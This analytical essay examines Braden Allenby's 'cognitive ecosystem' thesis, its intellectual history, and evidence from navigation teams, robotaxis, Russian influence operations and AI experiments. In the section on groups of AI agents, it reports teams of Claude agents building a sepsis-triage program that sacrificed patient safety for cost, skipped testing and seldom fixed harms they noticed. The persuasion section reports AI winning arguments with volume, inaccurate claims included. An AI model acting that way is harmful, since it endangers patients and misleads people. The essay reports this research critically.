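# Braden Allenby's "World Wide Weird" and the idea of a cognitive ecosystem

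## The essay and the earlier ideas it grew from

"World Wide Weird: Rise of the Cognitive Ecosystem" is an essay by Braden R. Allenby, published in the American policy quarterly *Issues in Science and Technology* in Spring 2021. It argues that artificial intelligence, social media, networked sensors, the trade in data and the institutions around them are joining into one global system. Allenby calls this system the cognitive ecosystem because its parts together perceive, learn, remember, solve problems and communicate, which are abilities people usually attribute to minds. Humans belong to it and still supply its goals, but they are a smaller part of it than they used to be. The engineers, firms and governments building it each see their own piece, so almost nobody has noticed the whole. Allenby expects it to reshape individual psychology, politics and the rivalry between states, and thinks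 that countries and companies able to work with it will succeed while the others fail.

Allenby is an environmental scientist and a lawyer. According to a biography published by Arizona State University's Center for Law, Science and Innovation, he has a BA from Yale, a law degree and a master's in economics from the University of Virginia, and a doctorate in environmental sciences from Rutgers. He joined the telephone company AT&T in 1983 as a regulatory attorney and left in 2004 as its vice president for environment, health and safety, having spent two of those years at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He then moved to Arizona State as a professor of engineering and, later, of law. Much of his earlier work was in industrial ecology, which treats factories and economies as systems through which materials and energy flow, much as they do through a forest. The essay is written in the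 manner of that field, as an inventory of components and the links between them, with case studies but no experiment or formal model.

Most of its ideas are older than 2021, and several are easier to judge in the texts where Allenby first worked them out.

### Three levels of technology

The oldest of these ideas is a way of sorting technologies by complexity. It is the central scheme of *The Techno-Human Condition*, the 2011 book that Allenby wrote with Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Allenby's university. The book grew out of a research project on transhumanism, the movement to enhance human bodies and minds with technology, according to *Book explores human-technology co-evolution* (2011), from the university's Ira A. Fulton Schools of Engineering. The scheme applies to any technology, and Allenby and Sarewitz (2011) explained it with a nuclear reactor in *We've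 made a world we cannot control*, a New Scientist article published two months after the Fukushima disaster.

At Level I the reactor is a machine that supplies steady electricity. It may be very complicated, but its function lies in the machine itself, and an engineer can tell whether it works. At Level II the same reactor is part of a network. It feeds a grid that supports manufacturing, transport and communications, so what the reactor does for people depends on a great deal outside the plant. Level III includes everything connected to the reactor, such as the movement of tectonic plates, public fear of climate change and the demand for higher living standards. At this level, human, built and natural systems adapt to one another in ways that Allenby and Sarewitz think nobody can ever fully understand.

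Allenby and Sarewitz used the scheme to explain the dispute over nuclear power after Fukushima. One side held that nuclear power was insanely risky, the other that new reactor designs would eliminate the risk. They found both positions incoherent because neither side kept the levels apart. Ordinary reasoning from cause to effect works at Level I, where one can trace what an action will do. It applies "only weakly at Level II," they wrote, and at Level III it can do more harm than good. Rob Harle's review of *The Techno-Human Condition* describes the book's parallel example of air travel. The jet is Level I, flight schedules and air traffic control are Level II, and an infection that reaches distant countries almost at once is Level III. Improving the jet does not stop the infection from spreading and may speed it up.

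Harle also complains that the book attacks Enlightenment reasoning while relying on it throughout. This does not refute the book, since one can reason carefully about the limits of reasoning, but it does point to a difficulty that the later texts inherit. If nobody can understand a Level III system, it is unclear what justifies confident statements about one. In 2021 Allenby calls the cognitive ecosystem "unperceived and unremarked" and in the next paragraph finds its characteristics "already clear." These claims can be reconciled, since a meteorologist can know what sort of thing a storm is without knowing where it will go. But this defends only a general description of the ecosystem, not forecasts about which countries will win.

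In 2011, Allenby and Sarewitz discussed thinking only in passing. They remarked that their readers had handed much of their memory to Google and their social relations to Facebook, and then the two writers turned to biotechnology and robots.

### Societies as information processors

Cognition became central to Allenby's work over the next few years, as his conference slides show. In *Slow Sunset of the Self*, Allenby (2015) contrasted an ape holding a bone with an ape that has a bone and some information about it, and called these two very different systems. (The 2021 essay opens with the same ape, from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, at the moment it sees that the bone is a weapon.) In *The Technological Context of Cybersecurity*, Allenby (2016) rejected the military doctrine that cyberspace is a domain of war like the sea, and described it instead as "an on-going evolution of cognitive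 capability beyond the human."

Those 2016 slides contain an early list of the elements of cognition. Like the later lists from 2019 and 2021, it includes perception, memory and reasoning. It also includes attention, awareness and emotion, which Allenby dropped from the later lists when he added learning and communication. He left out emotion because he regards it as a human shortcut that other cognitive systems probably will not need in the same way, but he gives no reason for leaving out awareness. A network of machines can satisfy the later, shorter list much more easily.

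The 2015 slides also included a premise that Allenby published two years later in his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *The Age of Weaponized Narrative, or, Where Have You Gone, Walter Cronkite?* He argued that people, institutions, societies and cultures all process information, whatever else they may be, so drastically changing the information around them changes how they work.

He needed the premise to explain a new kind of conflict, weaponized narrative, which he defined as the use of information and communication technologies to create and spread stories intended to undermine an adversary's institutions, identity and civilization. It sows confusion and widens social and political splits. The attacker does not need a coherent story of its own, because doubt about the existing ones is enough. Allenby had introduced the term in January 2017 with Joel Garreau, a law professor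 and former Washington Post journalist, and ASU News (2017) reported that the two were setting up a research initiative on it at Arizona State.

Allenby's 2017 definition of weaponized narrative generally excluded commercial stories. It also excluded stories that a government or movement aims at its own side to gain or keep power, so Russian propaganda counted if it was aimed at Ukrainians but not if it was aimed at Russians. The 2021 essay uses the term without defining it and drops this second restriction. In it, Allenby writes that activists use weaponized narratives on their own political bases.

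In outline, Allenby argues that as information multiplies, people can pick out the facts that suit the story their community prefers, and have less reason to notice any other. He adds that many people find the complexity overwhelming and retreat into simple, strong beliefs that support their identity. In his account, communities close themselves off and stop regarding outsiders as legitimate, and an adversary can then widen the gaps with few resources. For the first step, he cites counts from 2014, when Facebook users shared nearly 2.5 million items a minute and Twitter users posted nearly 300,000 times. These counts measure how much people send, but not how much anyone takes in or whether it changes what they do.

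In *White Paper on Weaponized Narrative*, a longer version of the same argument, Allenby (2017) grants that disinformation is ancient and that American divisions may be no worse than in earlier periods. He bases his case for novelty on eight trends arriving together, including advances in the science of human behavior, the new volume of information and the decline of trust in scientific facts. He also writes, in a sentence that does not appear in the magazine version, that artificial intelligence and data analysis bring about "the fragmentation of cognition across techno-human systems," as when people leave remembering to search engines, and produce new cognitive behaviors in complex settings. That sentence describes technology that has begun to do some of the processing, whereas in the magazine version technology mostly supplies information for people to process.

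### From infrastructure to ecosystem

By December 2019 this was the main claim. In *5G, AI, and big data*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Allenby (2019) named the whole system "cognitive infrastructure." Infrastructure, he argues, always does two jobs. An electricity network's obvious job is to deliver power, but its more important job is to make other things possible, such as electrified housing, industry and computing. People could see a canal or a railroad and knew why it mattered. The new infrastructure is harder to see because it is a "meta-infrastructure" spread over systems that look unrelated: wireless networks, AI programs, social media, household devices, cloud storage, and the people and communities who use them.

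To call this ecosystem cognitive, Allenby proposed a functional definition, under which a process counts as cognition because of what it does, whatever it is made of. He set aside the dictionary definition, which ties cognition to mental action and so to human beings. Under his definition, sensors serve as perception, data centers serve as memory, and AI programs connect them.

A post on the law school's blog has the new name in its title, "Allenby on The Emerging Cognitive Ecosystem," as the blog's index page shows (Center for Law, Science and Innovation, *Center's AI governance research featured by premier intergovernmental organization*). The post is undated, but the index lists the newest items first, and the post is just above a notice of a talk planned for "next month," on March 2, 2021. It probably went up in February 2021 or later, which is very close to the essay and possibly after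 it.

The content suggests that Allenby wrote the post before the essay. The post already divides the ecosystem into three domains, with "cognitive infrastructure" now the name of only one of them, and it lists four characteristics, while the essay lists six. It also repeats comparisons and numbers from the 2019 article that the essay omits or changes.

| | Bulletin article, December 2019 | Blog post, undated | Essay, Spring 2021 |
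|---|---|---|---|
| Name for the whole | cognitive infrastructure | cognitive ecosystem | cognitive ecosystem |
| "Cognitive infrastructure" means | the whole | one of three domains | one of three domains |
| Servers worldwide | 425 million | 425 million | no figure |
| Sensors | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 billion |
| Stored data by 2025 | 175 zettabytes | 125 zettabytes | 125 zettabytes |

The post was written between the article and the essay, and as one would expect, its figures for servers and sensors match the article's and its figure for stored data matches the essay's. (The essay's figure of a billion sensors is surely a slip, since Allenby puts them inside 25 to 50 billion connected objects.) All three texts make one claim in much the same words. In the 2019 version, "we are building a global cognitive infrastructure without recognizing it," and in the 2021 version, we are building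 an ecosystem without recognizing it.

Allenby never explains why he changed "infrastructure" to "ecosystem." "Infrastructure" suggests something that people planned and maintain, which is a poor fit for the complex adaptive system he was already describing in 2019. An ecosystem has no owner, and its parts adjust to one another. The essay's only source for the word is Edwin Hutchins, who studied how ship crews navigate and wrote of "the computational ecology of navigation tools." Allenby's years in industrial ecology may also have influenced the choice, but he doesn't cite them as a source. The online text of *World Wide Weird* at Issues in Science and Technology still uses the old term in places, as when it describes people working on pieces of "the larger cognitive infrastructure" without knowing what the whole can do. There the phrase can only mean the entire system.

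### What is new in 2021

Allenby's largest addition in 2021 is history, and it changes his claim. In 2019 he had presented a form of infrastructure "unlike any we've seen before," but in 2021 he says outright that the cognitive ecosystem is not new. He argues that people have always thought with the help of tools, books and institutions, but that the performance of the combined system is now reaching a tipping point. This claim is easier to believe than the earlier one but harder to test, because a test would require a measure of performance and a threshold, and Allenby supplies neither.

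The essay tells its history through two examples, the first of which is printing. In Allenby's account, newly literate German peasants receive populist tracts in 1530, "the Reformation happened," and the Enlightenment eventually follows. The date is late, since Luther's protest began in 1517 and the great peasant revolt came in 1524 and 1525. The passage is also too brief to separate the effects of printing from everything else that was going on. The example works as an illustration of ideas moving faster between thinkers and readers, but it is weak evidence about causes.

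The second example is better. In the 1980s, before satellite navigation, Hutchins watched the crew of a naval vessel work out its position. Several sailors took part, using instruments, charts and books, and no person or device held the entire procedure. Allenby draws two lessons from this. The first is that a group with its equipment can produce knowledge that none of its members produces alone. The second is that we resemble those sailors, each aware of the parts but not the whole. The example doesn't fully support the second lesson. The sailors may not have known every step of the procedure, but they knew that the ship had a navigation team and what it was for, while Allenby claims that people today do not know that the cognitive ecosystem exists.

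In *Cognitive Ecosystems*, a reply in Issues in Science and Technology, a research professor at Carnegie Mellon University read the essay as describing a long growth in complexity that is continuing. The professor added that the older systems, and control over them, were mostly local, a difference Allenby had not stressed.

"World Wide Weird" never uses the phrase "Level III", which comes from the three levels in *The Techno-Human Condition* (2011). Allenby includes that book in the recommended reading, along with the 2019 article and Hutchins's book, but he discusses only Hutchins in the text. The list omits the 2017 essay, although "World Wide Weird" uses its vocabulary throughout. Readers must therefore infer that the cognitive ecosystem is in effect a Level III system, viewed in terms of cognition. The inference is safe because both are too complex for the people inside them to grasp,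 and in both, sensible action on one part can have bad results for the whole. In 2021 Allenby contrasts a jet engine's monitoring system, which one company controls and understands, with self-driving cars, whose wider effects nobody can foresee. This is very nearly the old contrast between Level I and Level III.

The cognitive ecosystem does not match Level III exactly. Level III included tectonic plates and climate, while nature has almost no role in the essay, though the blog post still places the ecosystem in an age when human, natural and built systems are merging. More important, a level was a way of looking at something, so Allenby and Sarewitz could view the same reactor at all three levels. The cognitive ecosystem is meant to be an actual thing, with components, capabilities and a direction of growth, and the claim that it exists needs more evidence than the claim that a way of looking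 is useful.

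## What the cognitive ecosystem is and in what sense it thinks

Allenby defines cognition by its functions, and in the 2021 essay he lists its "typical functional elements" as perception, learning, differentiation, memory, reasoning and computation, information processing, problem-solving and decision-making, and communication with other cognitive systems, including signals between machines. He concedes that these elements are themselves hard to define, and he does not explain "differentiation," which presumably means telling one thing from another. He also does not say how many of the elements a system needs to count as cognitive.

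Allenby sorts the parts of the ecosystem into three domains. The data economy is the market that generates, refines and trades data. It includes payment systems that record what people buy. Cognitive infrastructure supplies cognitive functions, as when a neural network processes images from a security camera. Institutional and services infrastructure includes social media companies such as Facebook and WeChat, as well as the academic fields that explain how people decide, such as behavioral economics and neuroscience. Allenby admits the domains overlap. For example, he lists facial recognition under both the data economy and cognitive infrastructure, and he thinks China's social credit system draws on all three.

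He also gives the ecosystem six characteristics:

- It contains the functional components of cognition, and increasingly powerful networks link them.
- It works at many scales, in both scope and complexity.
- It extends over the whole world.
- It is developing new capabilities and behaviors as a system.
- It learns and processes information at every level, in ways that may include humans but are "not moderated by" them.
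- Competition between states and between companies drives it forward.

Global shipping also works at many scales, extends over the whole world and grows through competition, so those features alone don't show that the cognitive ecosystem thinks. That claim depends on its linked components, new behavior and learning.

### How a ship's crew finds its position

Allenby takes the navigation team that Edwin Hutchins studied as his model of a thinking system larger than one person. One sailor can navigate alone for most of a voyage, but near a harbor the work is too much for one person, and a team takes over. Seifert and Hutchins's *Learning from Error* describes how the team produces a "fix," the ship's position at a given moment.

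Bearing observers look at landmarks through telescopic sights and read each landmark's direction from the ship as three digits on a scale. On military ships, another sailor may write the numbers in a bearing book, according to The Nautical Almanac's *Piloting*. The plotter then turns each number into a line on the chart. The ship must lie on every line, so two lines are enough to locate it where they cross. The team always uses three lines, which form a small triangle. If one bearing is wrong, the triangle grows and the plotter can see that there is an error. The result helps the officer direct the ship's movements.

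Seifert and Hutchins found that these navigation teams made surprisingly many errors and corrected virtually all of them within the team. Sailors start by taking bearings and later move on to processing them, so whoever receives a number has usually done the job of producing it. They also overhear one another and take responsibility for any part of the work they can help with. Some ships add an evaluator, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and only watches for mistakes.

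Much of the thinking took place before the ship sailed, when somebody surveyed the coast and drew the chart and somebody else marked the scale on the sight. Allenby calls this stored work congealed cognition, a term that also covers standards and established practices. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) writes of computing in advance "not only partial results but also the means of computation." Allenby says that congealed cognition enhances human thinking. Hutchins is more precise, writing that the tools "transform the task the person has to do" (quoted in AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*). A sailor with a chart draws lines and looks where they meet instead of doing trigonometry.

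### The argument in steps

Allenby never sets out his case formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Cognition is whatever performs functions such as perception, memory and decision-making.
2. Networks of machines, institutions and people now perform all these functions around the world.
3. The networks are linked.
4. So the linked whole is a cognitive system.
5. The performance of this system is reaching a tipping point.

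Allenby defends the functional definition by pointing out that human thinking, with all its shortcuts, is an odd standard for all thinking. Even if he is right, the definition is broad enough to include a payroll office, which takes in information, remembers, calculates, decides and communicates. Allenby would probably accept this, since he thinks people have always formed cognitive systems with their tools and institutions. But then the word "cognitive" is not very informative, and the interesting questions are how well a system performs these functions and whether it performs them as a single unit. The definition also has no bearing on consciousness. At the end of the essay, Allenby compares the ecosystem to the God of medieval Europe, who knew every detail of a person's life, and calls the project "the construction of the Mind of God," but a list of functions cannot support these claims.

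The second step is easier to defend now than in 2021, because there is now a clear example of a network solving a problem. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions that a large number of AI agents worked together to produce OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Allenby's own evidence for this step is a set of large but unreliable numbers. His figures for sensors and stored data are both lower in the 2021 essay than in the 2019 article, where he credited them to the National Science Foundation and the market analysts IDC. The lower storage forecast is not a simple misprint, because it fits his statement that storage would nearly quadruple from 33 zettabytes in 2018. The earlier forecast would be more than a fivefold rise. He also says that connections between machines are "exploding," but the Cisco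 figures he cites, 17.1 billion in 2016 and 27.1 billion by 2021, amount to growth of just under 10% a year. None of this casts doubt on whether the functions exist, but the figures measure capacity, and stored data works as memory only if something can find the right piece at the right time.

### Do the parts make one system?

The argument is weakest where it moves from linked networks to a single cognitive system. The animals in a forest see, remember and signal to one another, but it does not follow that the forest itself sees.

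Hutchins uses the term "cognitive ecosystem" in a different sense. In *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition* (Hutchins, 2013), it means the web of cultural practices within which people think, such as queuing, reading and telling the time from a dial. The flight deck of an airliner is a part of that web where the practices are closely connected. The ecosystem is mostly the setting in which cognitive systems form. Two pilots entering a route into a computer are an example of such a system.

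Hutchins also denies that distributed cognition is a special kind of cognition. He calls it "a perspective on all of cognition," which applies even to a single brain, since a brain is a system of interacting neurons. He writes that no experiment could prove or disprove the perspective, because it makes no empirical claims. Allenby does make an empirical claim, that a new cognitive entity has come into being. Hutchins's perspective cannot show that this has happened, because it applies to the telegraph offices of 1900 as well as to today's networks.

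Hutchins comes closer to a test when he writes that the boundaries and centers of a cognitive system depend on how densely information flows in different parts of it. On the ship, information flows densely toward one product, the fix. The flow in the global ecosystem looks much more uneven. Engine data goes to the engine's manufacturer and shopping data goes to the shop, and Allenby gives no reason to think that much passes between them. Unevenness alone does not rule out a cognitive system, because Hutchins suspects that intelligent systems at every scale consist of dense clusters with sparser connections between them. The navigation team, however, produces the fix as a team, while Allenby names effects of the ecosystem, such as divided electorates, but no perception, memory or decision that belongs to the whole.

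Competition, one of Allenby's six characteristics, adds to the difficulty because rivals have good reason to keep their data from each other. His example of machines learning together, "each Tesla teaches other Teslas," involves only one company's cars, and he gives no example of a Tesla teaching a competitor's car.

These objections do not apply to a more modest claim Allenby made in 2019, because a medium does not have to think. He described cognitive infrastructure as the medium in which war, politics and psychological manipulation increasingly take place, which is close to what Hutchins means by an ecosystem. Hutchins also partly supports Allenby's complaint that nobody sees the whole. He writes that the cognitive ecosystem "falls into the cracks among the academic disciplines," so that little is known about how it works.

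Distinguishing the parts from the whole also helps with an apparent contradiction in what Allenby says about people. He says that humans do not moderate the ecosystem's learning and information processing, but also that they supply its motivation, goals and ethics, control what kinds of data it develops, and supervise the training of AI. On the most charitable reading, people set the aims of each part, the processing then runs without anyone's approval, and nobody directs the whole. For instance, engineers decide what counts as good driving, but no person has to approve each lesson that passes from one car to another. Allenby encourages this reading when he writes that human goals tend to reflect local conditions and not the state of the global ecosystem. But if every goal is local, the whole has no goal, and it is hard to see in what sense it makes decisions.

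### Jet engines and self-driving cars

Allenby contrasts jet engines with self-driving cars to show how much cognitive systems can differ in complexity. General Electric fits its jet engines with sensors that send data on temperature, vibration and flight conditions to machine-learning systems. Before the pandemic, Allenby writes, a GE center in Dubai analyzed 10 gigabytes of data from the engines of Emirates' Boeing 777s every few seconds. Emirates used these data to cut unscheduled maintenance by 50% and increase the time its engines spent on the wing by 20%, though Allenby does not give the period or the baseline. GE also combines data from many airlines to find systemic faults and improve its designs. The system's output, a safer and more efficient engine, is predictable.

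Self-driving cars also send data to a central learning system, which updates them all. But they share the road with children on bicycles, and the future of the cars depends on insurers, regulators, shipping companies and customers as well as engineers. Allenby calls the consequences of using them worldwide "profoundly unknowable." He wonders about mass unemployment, safer cars, the collapse of car insurance and an end to suburbs. He also observes that the technology was proving far harder than people had predicted.

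Driverless taxis now work. Oh reports in *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in the spring of 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that by the end of October the company was operating in 15 American cities and planning to open in London and Tokyo. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Over that distance, in five metropolitan areas, they had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury.

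One of Allenby's unknowable questions, whether the cars would be safer, has an answer in those five areas. The larger questions about jobs, insurance and cities are still open, as is whether the business can make money. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, Hong reports. The many parties that Allenby described are also still involved. Two federal safety agencies were investigating Waymo's robotaxis in the spring, according to Digital Today.

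Waymo's record suggests that Allenby's contrast depends heavily on where one draws the line around each technology. A robotaxi fleet, like GE's engines, is a learning system run by one company, with measurable results. Air travel as a whole is as open-ended as road traffic. The three levels of the 2011 book allowed for this, but in 2021 Allenby treats the engine system as inherently simple and the cars as inherently complex.

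### Groups of AI agents

Researchers can now test a small version of Allenby's idea by comparing a single AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, with a group of agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a lone agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each combination of model and setup about 30 times. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for savings.

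The teams gave up more than the lone agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, a news recommender that had to weigh misinformation against page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A model's behavior alone was not enough to predict how a team using it would behave.

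Transcripts of the sepsis runs show much of why teams did worse than lone agents. Agents in teams kept to their own modules. They tested the finished program on real data less often than lone agents did, noticed less often that it would harm patients, and tried less often to fix it when they did notice. The lone agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models, but fell to 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviors. The behaviors explained less of the difference for the news recommender. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a safety lead, an agent with the authority to change anyone's code. The navigation teams had comparable safeguards in their evaluator and in sailors who watched one another's work.

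Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that serve different people but share a resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and ran them with up to five Claude, GPT and Qwen models. In each scenario they compared a team of agents, one for each person, with a single coordinator agent that served everybody. The coordinator did better in all four settings. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, for example, teams of Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. Participation also fell as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted at least once, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen.

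Their simulated clinic bears most directly on Allenby's argument. Agents had to book urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the routine patients they displaced. In scenarios where the medical facts arrived piecemeal over several calls, the Opus 5 teams succeeded 70% of the time, against 85% for the coordinator. Yet for 80% of the patients the teams failed, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. The team had linked perception, memory and communication, and still did not make the booking. Across all the clinic scenarios run both with and without messaging, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0% of the time when their agents had only the calendar and shared notes, against 69.5% when they could message one another. Hutchins had reached a similar conclusion from computer simulations in the 1990s, finding that more communication is not always better. Good instructions, however, raised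 the messaging teams' success to 95%, well above the coordinator's 84%.

These experiments contained only machines, while Allenby's ecosystem includes people. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, tested GPT agents both alone and in groups with people. When groups of 50 agents chose between two roads after reading a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, they crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the average travel time was 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people.

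This is good evidence for emergence in small systems. Groups of agents do things that the same agents do not do alone, sometimes for the better. Paliskara and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated firms of AI agents were more effective than individual agents, though less aligned with the values their developers intended. But these groups were far from a global mind, since they had at most about fifty members and a defined task. The results also count against Allenby's view that nobody inside such a system can grasp it. Hutchins wrote in 1995 that a group's cognitive properties depend on its organization and cannot be predicted from its members alone. The researchers who studied AI teams traced some of the failures to how the teams were organized, and often improved the results by changing that organization.

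### What would measure the tipping point?

Allenby places the tipping point where the volume, speed and complexity of information exceed anything that "humans and their institutions are accustomed to." This standard depends on what people are used to, which changes over time, so printing, his own example, would presumably have met it in its day.

Elsewhere he writes of "a step change in the cognitive capability of techno-human systems," which is more promising because researchers can measure capability. They could choose a task, compare a linked system with its best part working alone, and repeat the comparison over several years. A tipping point would appear as a sudden rise in the system's advantage that better parts could not explain. Srinivasan and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind, and there was no sign of a tipping point in their results, since the difference between teams and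 lone agents followed no clear trend as the models became more capable.

One could also measure the links between systems. If information began to flow between hospitals, banks and car fleets almost as densely as it flows within each of them, that would be a reason, by Hutchins's criterion, to think that separate systems were merging into one. Allenby offers only totals of devices and data, which could rise just as fast if the systems stayed separate.

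## Can the system steer populations? Russian influence and Chinese social credit

Allenby thinks the cognitive ecosystem can shape people as well as inform or distract them. He writes that human identity and behavior "are themselves becoming design spaces," meaning that someone with the right tools can shape them on purpose. His main evidence is Russia's interference in the 2016 American election and China's social credit system. Russia was attacking a foreign public and China is managing its own, but for Allenby's argument to hold, both governments must be able to pick a result in advance and get a large population to produce it.

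### The theory of reflexive control

Allenby calls the Russian method reflexive control, a Soviet theory of leading opponents to choose freely what the controller wants. He places its development in the 1970s. Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, dates the first research to the early 1960s and treats Vladimir Lefebvre as the leading authority. Chotikul (1986), in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, suggests that the practice is as old as the Soviet state and that cybernetics, the science of control and feedback, helped turn it into a formal theory.

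The theory assumes that commanders act on their picture of a situation, which may be wrong. They build that picture with what Soviet writers called a filter, the concepts, knowledge and experience they use to separate useful information from useless and true from false. The controller studies the filter, finds its weak point and supplies information that will get through and lead the opponent to make the desired decision independently. Both sides can do this, so the advantage goes to the side that better predicts how its opponent reasons, including how the opponent reasons about that side.

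Thomas's most vivid example comes from Moscow in October 1993, when rebellious members of parliament were occupying the Russian White House. The security services let protesters overrun a police communications post. A staged conversation then came over the radio, in which two senior officers discussed storming the building and killing "the Chechen," meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi appeared on the balcony and told the crowd to seize the Ostankino television station. This gave President Yeltsin grounds to act against them. Thomas reports that the military "reputedly" planned it this way. The besieged politicians might have made the same appeal without the radio message.

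Even if the story is true, it involved a single decision and two men whose fears were obvious, whereas an election involves millions of strangers, each with a different filter. Allenby argues that conditions have changed since the 1970s, citing powerful networks, machines that perform cognitive functions, far more knowledge of how people decide, and fierce competition between states and companies. The Russian theorists were less sure that technology would help. One of them, Colonel S. Leonenko, thought computers could make reflexive control harder, because an opponent could use them to check information and detect the deception. He also thought they might make it easier in some cases, because a computer has no intuition.

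Allenby is cautious at first about 2016, writing that Russia "appears" to have gained reflexive control of "at least some American voters across the political spectrum." Later in the essay he drops this caution and writes of the "increasing success" of Russia's campaigns, though he has given no data on voters. He was more careful in his 2017 article in Issues in Science and Technology, where he noted that experts disagreed about whether firms that target voters with personalized messages had decided the American election or the Brexit vote. He called the question "beside the point" because the ability to manipulate individuals would arrive soon if it had not already.

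He also wrote in 2017 that Russia probably did not expect its campaign to elect Donald Trump and would have counted anything that weakened America's moral authority as a victory. This is a plausible account of Russian aims, but it describes disrupting a country's politics, which is much easier than steering them. Reflexive control, as the Soviet theorists defined it, requires the target to make a particular decision, and on this account Russia did not need one.

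### What the Russian accounts did in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) tested the claim most directly in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The Internet Research Agency was an organization close to the Russian government that ran social media accounts posing as Americans. Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again shortly before the election, and the polling firm YouGov asked afterward how they had voted. The researchers also collected the posts from every account these people followed, 1.2 billion in all, and picked out those from the Russian accounts.

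Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one post from the Russian campaign on Twitter. But 1% of the users in the sample received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the typical user's feed contained no Russian posts. The average was about 4 a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians.

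On Twitter, people who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents. Most of the Russian effort there reached people already likely to vote for Trump. This fits poorly with Allenby's picture of voters across the political spectrum coming under control.

Eady and colleagues then looked at whether people who had received more Russian posts changed more between the surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between the number of posts received and changes in people's opinions on eight issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their voting. Their best estimate is that the Russian posts lowered Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

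This is good evidence against a large effect on Twitter, but not against every effect of the whole operation. The study was not a randomized experiment, and the researchers knew which posts were in people's feeds but not which ones people read. Exposure was so concentrated that about 15 people in the sample account for most of it. The data also leave out Facebook and the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails, which reached the public largely through ordinary news coverage. Because Allenby says only "at least some" voters, an average effect near zero cannot strictly refute him. But a claim that a few unidentified people changed their minds cannot support a conclusion about whole populations.

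Eady and colleagues also suggest that Russia's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that its campaign had worked. Doubts about the 2016 result may have made people more willing to believe later claims of voter fraud. If so, essays that credit Russia with controlling voters, including Allenby's, add to the effect.

In *Network Propaganda* (2018), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler and his Harvard colleagues Robert Faris and Hal Roberts give a different explanation of what had changed by 2016. They mapped how political stories spread through American media and found that conservative outlets formed a largely separate network in which false stories that suited the audience went uncorrected, while the rest of the media still checked one another. Americans on both sides had the same smartphones, Facebook and Russian trolls, so technology alone cannot explain the difference. The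 three trace it to decades of political and commercial history, including talk radio and Fox News.

Media companies are part of Allenby's ecosystem, as he could point out, but he explains 2016 by new networks and new knowledge of psychology. If Benkler is right, the more important causes were already in place. *Donetsk Don't Tell* (2025), an article on Russian influence operations in Ukraine, also questions the emphasis on new media. It theorizes that television is better than social media at both spreading a message and persuading people.

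### Can AI do it better?

None of this evidence involves today's AI, and Allenby's argument is partly about where the technology is going. The new evidence on persuasion in general supports him. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change strangers' minds about British policy questions in typed conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. AI moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for canvassers.

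The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of its writing. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. This is probably the best experimental support for Allenby's claim that the volume and speed of information were starting to exceed what people can handle.

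But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

Allenby's prediction about personalized manipulation has less support. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain and 19 language models in which tailoring the argument to the person made little difference. Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found no evidence that tailored messages were much more persuasive than a single generic one. If these findings hold, the detailed personal data that Allenby considers so powerful may be less useful to a propagandist than a long list of claims.

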